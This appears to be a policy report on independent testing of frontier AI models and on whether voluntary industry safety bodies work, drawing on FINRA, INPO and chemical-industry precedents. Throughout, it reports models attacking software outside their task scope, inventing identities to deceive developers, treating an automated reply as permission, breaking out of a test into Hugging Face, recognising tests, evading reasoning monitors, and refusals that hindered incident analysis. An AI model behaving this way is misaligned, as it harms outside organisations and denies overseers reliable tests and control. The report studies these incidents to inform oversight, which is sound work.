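| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

METR considered none of these figures robust, but it still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that judgement on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent review relied partly on the developer's own numbers.

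It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything in response. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI disclosed this and advised users to supervise the model on long jobs, which removes much of the benefit of an agent that works alone.

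UK AISI's review of GPT-6 Astra examined the model's conduct more than its skill. UK AISI tested whether the model, when given a security task, would attack software outside the scope of that task. It did this before Astra's public release began on 3 September, and published its findings on 28 September. The system card OpenAI issued with the model had already described the outside testers' findings, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

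In a simulation with the classifiers off, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to make the scope explicit, the model still occasionally attacked. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval.

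OpenAI had described the same model as better aligned than its predecessor. In its simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results could be right, because a model has far fewer reasons to attack anyone in office coding than in a hacking exercise. A more skilled model will also complete more of the attacks it begins, so the rise from 6.3% to 29.2% partly reflects ability. Still, the difference is a good argument for outside testers, who can choose a situation that the developer did not.

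OpenAI released Astra with classifiers designed to block this kind of attack and said it was deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour broadly. It is unclear whether UK AISI's result prompted any of this.

### Tests that the best models always pass

UK AISI's next range, Zero Energy, ran automated security software, which "The Last Ones" lacked. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design, and nobody planted an attack route. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault did not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

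If a model always beats a range, the range shows only the minimum the model can do. If GPT-6.3 also beats it every time, UK AISI will learn almost nothing about how much better it is, except perhaps from how fast it finishes. UK AISI thinks the Astra models' abilities probably exceed what it reported, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

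The range was also easier than UK AISI intended. A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login details. No human defenders were watching, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well with the simulation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

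Another outside tester, Irregular, reached a more reassuring conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success of 100% on network attack challenges and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% on evading detection, and no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular and UK AISI may disagree because they define "hardened" differently. Regulators who want to write "cannot attack a hardened network" into a threshold would first have to define the term.

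OpenAI told reporters that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI published on 1 December, two weeks after the model went on sale. OpenAI pointed out that the public version has stricter safeguards and that broader access requires an additional security review. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) makes clear that the testers had switched those safeguards off.

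A month is enough time to run such a test but not to build one. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so all 12 runs cost perhaps $2,000. Building the range took five months. Reviewers therefore have to guess how good a model will be well before it exists, and in this case some of the best-informed testers guessed too low.

Computing power matters too, because a model often does better when it can work longer. In the Mythos Preview tests, UK AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget might get further than the reviewer.

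### Models that notice the test, and models that change

Some models can detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better during the test. UK AISI called this the main limitation of its supply-chain findings. Testers check for such behavior partly by reading the model's written reasoning, but that evidence is hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It may have detected tests less often, or detected them without writing that down.

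OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects this to make evaluations more misleading over time. He also thinks OpenAI has no evident plan to fix the weakening of its monitors.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring because it was so easy to see. OpenAI had caught it, reported it and shared details of internal incidents, which suggested to METR that worse tendencies would also come to light. By the same reasoning, METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves better or is hiding its misconduct requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. In METR's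 view, a traditional pre-deployment review cannot do this, so extending the review from 30 days to 60 would not help much.

Developers also keep changing models after the reviewers have finished. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from 3 could be luck with so few attempts, but the newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what frontier models can do. Anyone relying on the April result would have underestimated the newer version.

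A model can change while it is being reviewed. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November, 11 days into its work and a week before its final report. OpenAI could not fix what SecureBio had found without changing the model, but every fix leaves less time to check that it works.

### Money and staff

CAISI, now officially CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director. The centre had stopped publishing its findings about how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

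OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Meanwhile, the centre gets outside help from Scale AI, a private company, which in October published a benchmark for judging chemistry risks as part of their partnership, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

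A fixed review period makes a small staff more of a problem. If three developers submitted models in the same month, the reviewers would have to divide their attention or let one review run past its deadline. Under a voluntary scheme, the developer whose review ran late could release the model without waiting. The centre could choose which models to examine closely, but then a company might truthfully say it had submitted a model for government review when the government had barely looked at it.

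Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could tone down findings to please the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders are unlikely to notice if findings change.

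### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

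A review tied to a release date would not have covered this incident. The agents harmed Hugging Face during a test in OpenAI's own environment, and the harm did not depend on any customer having access to them. An outside reviewer could have helped only by examining the test's containment before OpenAI ran it. OpenAI now accepts that models as capable as Astra need safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

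Safeguards on American frontier models also hindered Hugging Face's staff when they tried to use the models to analyse the attack, so the staff used GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, instead.

Reviewers face the same danger. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to get the code approved. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

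UK AISI has since tightened the security of its tests, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. That is sensible, but the model could not download tools, so reviewers learn less from the test about what a real attacker could do. A standards body that tested every frontier model with safeguards off would have to make the same trade-off many times a year. Its laboratories would also be an attractive target for thieves, because they would hold the most dangerous versions of those models.

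Ordinary internal use falls outside a release review too. Eli Tyre, responding to Hassabis's proposal, asked whether a company could avoid review by never releasing a model and using it only to build more powerful ones. It seems a company could, if the review period is counted back from release. This is becoming a practical question, because GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI's staff were using it before the public could.

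### Four levels of assurance

Six months before the Hugging Face breach, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors look beyond a company's products and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI, the security of its data and how it makes decisions about safety. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

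AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like this kind of audit because it used API access, a questionnaire and borrowed benchmark scores. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach it soon.

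At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would take even less on trust. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. For example, to be sure that a company was not using an undisclosed model, an auditor would have to account for nearly all of the company's computing power, and the company would worry that this would expose its secrets.

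Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might study a model's internals, how the company trained it, records of who uses the company's computers and for what, and the minutes of safety decisions. They might also interview staff. Little of this fits into 30 days, and much of it is not tied to a particular release. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest deep audits at regular intervals, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly. Each conclusion would carry conditions and lapse once they no longer held. Under that rule, UK AISI's April result for Mythos Preview might have expired when Anthropic produced the newer version.

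The paper deserves some scepticism, because several of its many authors work for organisations that would carry out or insure such audits. But they are open about the risk that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and they want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. The incidents later that year also support their view that a model can do harm before anyone deploys it outside the company.

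### What happens after a dangerous result

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thinks Hassabis's plan lacks its most important part. He wrote that the proposed body would evaluate whether models are dangerous but have "no plan for what to do once they are". He also criticized Hassabis for writing only that "experts disagree" about the risks, when some experts put the chance of total catastrophe at around 5% and others at 50% or more.

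This description is a little unfair because the plan includes an eventual bar on American deployment and a possible slowdown. Aaron Scher, another critic, doubts that such a body could order a slowdown, check that companies were complying or force them to comply. He wants an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. Connor Leahy would prohibit superintelligence outright and opposes giving the industry regulatory power.

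Other readers were more welcoming. Jack Clark of Anthropic praised the plan for having third parties test models and using the results to develop standards that inform policy. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) considers the plan far better than nothing but insufficient, and wants a government regulator above the industry body.

How much Soares's objection matters depends on what the reviewers find. When SecureBio found a model that had stopped refusing certain requests, the remedy was obvious and OpenAI applied it within weeks. But if reviewers find a model that attacks targets outside its instructions, developers can add classifiers and monitors but may not know how to train the tendency out of it, and UK AISI warns that monitoring could become less reliable as models improve. Barring the model from sale would not solve the problem either, since the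 developer would still have the weights and could keep using the model internally.

The body could answer much of the objection by announcing in advance which results would stop a release, which of them would also restrict internal use, and who could lift the restriction. Such rules would still be voluntary at first, and they would need tests with clear results. If the rule had been to halt any model with a time horizon above 100 hours, METR could not have said whether GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the limit.

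## Whether members of a voluntary body keep its rules

A standards body could announce in advance which test results would stop a release, but this would work only if its members complied when a valuable launch was at stake. The AI companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments published evidence of doing, on average, about half of what they had promised, and they did best on promises that required little of them.

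Companies in older industries have a mixed record of keeping voluntary rules. American nuclear operators submitted to tough inspections by their peers, but chemical companies in a voluntary programme cut pollution no faster than companies outside it. Much of the difference came from how each body treated companies that broke its rules.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company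 and indicator and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple, which had had the least time, came last with 13%.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can trace their origin, averaging 92.2%. But half of them made no audio or visual models and received the credit automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise the models.

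The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company scored above two-thirds, and the average would be only 21% even if the other five had all scored that high.

Two of the indicators are close to what a standards body would ask for, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met both. They had a recognised way of sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the American institute, and they had tested their models for every kind of risk the commitments named.

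These scores measure disclosure, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without saying so. That is plausible for the security of model weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their defences. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave credit for fairly modest steps when a commitment was vague. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also describes companies as inconsistent in keeping their promises, but it appears to rely on the same study, so it isn't independent confirmation.

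The scores also do not show that the commitments changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need evidence of what the same companies would have done without signing, which nobody collected.

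### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

Each company that signed the Seoul commitments, first announced at a summit in May 2024, promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework by November 2025. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, among them Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2.

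Publishing a document is about the easiest promise to keep, and anyone can check it, so a 40% failure rate is poor. Still, more than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, after the Seoul summit, and some probably wrote theirs because they had promised to.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the content of 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall is not due to immature science.

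These percentages rate what companies promise, not whether they keep those promises. A company could keep every promise in a weak framework and still score 10%. Weak wording also makes compliance harder to check. Most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and an auditor could never show that a company had broken a promise to consider something.

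None of the 12 companies promised to let external evaluators write their reports without interference, so all scored zero on that criterion. This is consistent with METR's experience in June, when OpenAI kept the right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification.

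Outsiders can check compliance only if a company lets them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) states that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and names Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the most notable companies that had agreed to outside reviews. Anthropic's review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the safeguards worked.

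Rost (2026) gives a harsher assessment in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. He rates six ways of governing AI against six requirements from political theory, and voluntary commitments by AI companies fail four of them, more than any other arrangement. On accountability, he says outsiders cannot observe a company's conduct, demand an explanation or impose consequences. He overstates the lack of observation, since METR and UK AISI do observe some of what the companies do, but he is right that neither can impose consequences. Rost is the only rater, and he acknowledges that another analyst could reasonably reach different conclusions.

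### A pledge withdrawn and a model withheld

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that unconditional pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

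A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops and its rivals do not, the rivals take the lead and the world may be no safer. Openly revising a promise is also better than quietly breaking it. But the old pledge mattered most in a close race, which is when the new policy stops applying. Only one company can be well ahead of the rest, so if every developer adopted the same condition, at most one would ever have to pause.

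The revision also seems to be in tension with the Seoul promise, which Anthropic had signed and which makes no exception for close competition. Nobody has the authority to decide whether the two are compatible. Rost makes a similar point about an earlier revision of the policy in May 2025, writing that outside observers thought it weakened several commitments but no external body could object or demand a justification.

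In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The law firm TLT (2026) describes the problem as alignment failures. No standards body had ordered OpenAI to give up this major launch.

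OpenAI's decision is good evidence for Mark Zuckerberg's view, reported by Fladgate, that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. A company that sells agents to businesses does not want them accessing other people's systems without permission. But OpenAI made the decision after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and gained unauthorised access to government websites in two countries, and it might have decided differently without those incidents.

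OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after news of the cancellation. Because that model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, outsiders cannot easily judge whether OpenAI removed the fault or the model became better at hiding it.

Neither company broke a rule in these cases. Anthropic changed its rule before it could force a pause, and OpenAI used its own judgement. In both cases, the company's leaders decided what safety required at the time, and a different chief executive or closer competition could lead to a different decision. A shared rule would help with competitive pressure only if each company trusted its rivals to comply.

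A company can also break a rule it intends to follow. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. A written promise to shut down a misbehaving model would not have prevented this, but an inspector who tested the switch beforehand might have.

### FINRA's legal powers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had FINRA in mind as the model for an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). FINRA gets its authority from federal law and does not depend on its members' goodwill.

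The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires most brokers who deal with the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to join a registered securities association. For ordinary brokerage firms, that association is FINRA. A firm that resigns from FINRA in protest at a rule therefore also gives up its brokerage business with the public.

FINRA must file its rule changes with the SEC, which approves or rejects most of them after public comment and can amend FINRA's rules itself. FINRA examines its members and can demand their records. If it finds a breach, it can fine, suspend or expel the firm, or bar individuals from the industry. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

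Courts have begun to limit the power to expel. In 2024 a federal appeals court held, in a case brought by Alpine Securities, that FINRA could not expel the firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges doubted that a private body could constitutionally have the final say, even temporarily, on whether a company stays in business. An AI body that could keep models off the American market would probably face the same challenge, so it would need a government agency able to review its decisions quickly.

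Without a statute, a copy of FINRA would lack most of FINRA's power to enforce its rules. A developer that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its model. The body could collect a fine only if the developer had agreed by contract to pay it. Expelling a developer could also be risky for the remaining members, because competitors who jointly shut out a rival may violate antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held the exchange liable after it made its members cut their private wire connections to a non-member broker without giving him a hearing. SEC supervision gives securities bodies some protection from such claims, and SAFA would have no equivalent.

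Putting an AI body under the SEC would not require developers to join it without new legislation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That overlooks the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises the National Futures Association, but its statute does not require AI developers to join such a body either.

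A body with legal powers may also fail to use them. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that its fines were too low and that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted" to warn investors. Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found at least 13 brokerages that deserved the label, although FINRA had applied it to none in the first year. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, but it based its criticism on public records of complaints and regulatory events.

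### What Responsible Care did to pollution

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with much weaker powers. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and relations with neighbours. Members had to adopt the codes, but during the 1990s they assessed their own progress, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

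Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which industrial plants must report their emissions each year. They weighted emissions by toxicity, because some chemicals are far more harmful than others. They counted a plant as relatively clean if it emitted less than they estimated for a plant of its size and branch of the industry. They then combined the results for each company's plants and compared the progress of members and non-members.

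Pollution fell across the industry, but joining the programme did not speed up the improvement. King and Lenox found some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that without penalties, a company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others.

They also found that companies with worse pollution records for their line of business were more likely to join. This reverses the selection effect, in which careful companies volunteer first. Heavy polluters had more to gain from a better reputation. An AI standards body could likewise attract both the most careful developers and those most in need of good publicity, so customers would learn little from a membership list alone.

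*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) supports the finding on pollution. It estimated that plants in the programme had about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside it. In a companion paper, the same two economists found that members' plants had fewer industrial accidents. One possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI scheme should work best against failures that hurt the developer, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, and worst against harm to strangers.

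King and Lenox could do this study only because the law made members and non-members report the same data. There is no comparable record of dangerous incidents or near misses across AI developers. If SAFA started tomorrow, researchers in 2030 would have trouble finding out whether its members had become safer than other developers. SAFA plans to write common rules for reporting incidents, but these would give researchers data only on its members.

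### Why nuclear operators did better

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff from other operators, watches people at work, interviews them and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant, and the chief executives see how their plants compare with everyone else's. A bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers, whose opinion nuclear executives care about most. It can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

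The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can fine an operator or shut down a plant. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's peer pressure had more effect once the NRC had acted. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed its criticism with the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

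Rees's title refers to the incentive that sustained the system. Another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had reason to care how the others ran theirs.

By the late 1990s, a typical American reactor had fewer than one unplanned automatic shutdown a year, down from several in the early 1980s. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, since the NRC tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

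Some of INPO's advantages would be hard to copy. In its early decades, most operators were regional monopolies that could often recover safety costs through regulated electricity prices. They did not compete for customers, so they could share technical lessons without helping a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages frankness but requires the public to trust that someone is acting on the reports. That trust is easier to give when the NRC also regulates the plants than it would be if the review body had no outside oversight.

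### How SAFA and the accord measure up

These three cases suggest five conditions for self-regulation to work. Companies must lose something by staying outside the body. The rules must be specific enough for someone else to recognise a breach, and inspectors must see the actual work. The penalty for a breach must matter to the company, and a public regulator must be able to step in when the body fails. Three cases are too few to prove that all five conditions are necessary, and FINRA's critics would say that the five together are not sufficient.

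| Condition | FINRA | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | SAFA as planned | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying out | Cannot do ordinary brokerage | Loss of trade association membership | Loss of insurance | None announced | Political pressure only |
| Specific rules | Yes | Mostly about management, without emission limits | Yes | Intended | Minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 |
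| Inspection of the actual work | Yes | Mostly self-assessment | Yes, by peers | Accredited auditors; own testing undecided | An external auditor for each company |
| Penalty for a breach | Fine, suspension or expulsion | No expulsions | Poor grade, higher premiums | None announced | None |
| Regulator behind it | SEC | Environmental regulator, but not for the codes | NRC | None | None with a duty to enforce it |

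SAFA does best on specific rules, because spelling out its founders' earlier commitments would address the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found. Accredited auditors could also inspect companies better than the companies inspect themselves, provided the auditors can see internal systems and have the right to publish. The founders have announced nothing that would make a developer join SAFA, stay in it or follow its rules.

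The accord is weaker on common rules because it does not appoint a shared auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies have said they will meet regularly to establish standards. Until those standards exist, good marks from different companies' auditors may not mean the same thing.

But the accord asks some signatories for much more than they had promised before. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI only 10% each for their commitments to external audits, and OpenAI and Meta zero for internal audits. Only three of the 12 companies they studied had any notable board-level oversight of risk, and only two of those, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver, scored highly. The accord's deadlines make it easier to test than most earlier promises. If Meta and xAI hire credible auditors by the end of December and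 give them real access, outsiders will be able to verify that the companies have changed their behaviour.

The government could also enforce the rules informally. It intervened twice in the summer of 2026, so a developer that ignored an alarming audit could reasonably expect it to intervene again. That possibility gives SAFA and the accord more backing than the table suggests. But it is a poor substitute for the NRC, because nobody knows in advance what will trigger an intervention, and the administration's willingness to act may depend more on politics than on the audit.

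Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts the practical case for starting with companies that volunteer. But he told reporters that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules and that independent auditors must check whether companies meet the standards, according to Kahn. Londono (2026) is more favorable to self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation.

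AI developers partly share the nuclear industry's collective fear of an accident. After the Hugging Face breach, the public became alarmed about the whole industry, and companies that had nothing to do with the breach faced questions about their own agents. But a developer can also gain customers when a competitor's model fails. Developers will have the strongest incentive to police one another over disasters big enough to lead to regulation of the whole industry, and a weak incentive over the smaller failures that might give early warning of them.

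### Who pays and who knows how to test

Capture happens when companies come to control the decisions of the body that is supposed to police them. Even without a bribe, a reviewer who depends on a developer for next year's budget, and perhaps for a next job, may hesitate to fail that developer's most important model.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The sellers of financial products paid the agencies to rate those products, which damaged public trust when the crisis came. FINRA tries to guard against such conflicts of interest with a board that has more public members than industry representatives, but this may not be enough because the public members can acquire conflicts of their own over time.

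An AI body funded by voluntary contributions could not compel its members to pay, whereas brokers must pay FINRA's fees even when they object to its rulings. If one of SAFA's three founders threatened to leave after a bad result, the body might lose much of its income and its access to that company's models at the same time. Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies commit both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This would help, but the body would be vulnerable again at each renewal.

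The industry's best reply is that almost nobody else can review frontier models. Government testers are short of money and staff, and Nguyen and colleagues agree that expertise has become concentrated in private companies. A reviewer's independence doesn't help if they miss a dangerous capability. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that insiders can be demanding inspectors of their peers, and that they notice things an outsider would miss.

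This reply justifies letting companies help build tests, but not letting them decide what counts as a pass. Nguyen and colleagues would separate the tasks. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety specifications, companies would fund shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations would carry out the evaluations. They suggest combining the national security experience of the research institute RAND with the civil rights expertise of groups such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. To increase the supply of evaluators, they would offer scholarships in return for public service and set conflict-of-interest rules to keep people from treating evaluation as a brief stop before a job at a developer.

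Their division is sensible, but it needs a funder. The American testing centre has no money to spare for a large new task, and foundations interested in AI safety may have financial ties to the developers. A compulsory levy on frontier developers would be steadier than donations, but it would require a law, so the funding could not be entirely voluntary.

Until then, a cheaper protection is to guarantee reviewers the right to publish. A captured reviewer can soften a judgement more easily than a published result that other experts can compare with their own. Developers would need a chance to remove trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but they should not be able to remove the conclusion.

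### How the Federal Trade Commission could enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can have legal force once a company makes it in public, because Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To show deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must identify a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers and is material, so that it would probably affect what they buy or use.

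If a developer advertises that an independent auditor tests every model before release, and the FTC learns that it skipped the audit for its latest one, the agency could demand documents, compare the claim with what happened and bring a case. Most companies settle by accepting an order, often lasting 20 years, that may require them to stop making false claims and submit to outside assessments. Breaking the order can lead to large fines. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order.

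The FTC has used this power to police an industry code. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a self-regulatory body it belonged to. SAFA could use this precedent by requiring every member to state publicly that it follows SAFA's rules. A member that secretly ignored them would then risk a federal case.

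Google faced a fine partly because it was already under an FTC order from the previous year. A company that deceives customers for the first time usually gets an order without a civil penalty, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed one of the agency's main ways to recover money for consumers. The FTC also has to learn of the breach, often from a whistleblower or a journalist, and its investigations can take years, by which time a frontier model may be obsolete.

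The test of deception fits some AI promises badly. It protects customers, but the victims of a cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. A promise made to the president or at an international summit may not influence anyone's purchase. A statement such as "we may consider pausing" is too vague to be false. Legal risk may also weaken promises, because a cautious lawyer will advise the company to replace "will" with "may".

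California's frontier AI law, SB 53, partly addresses this problem. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them, but that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A fine of that size would also matter little to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

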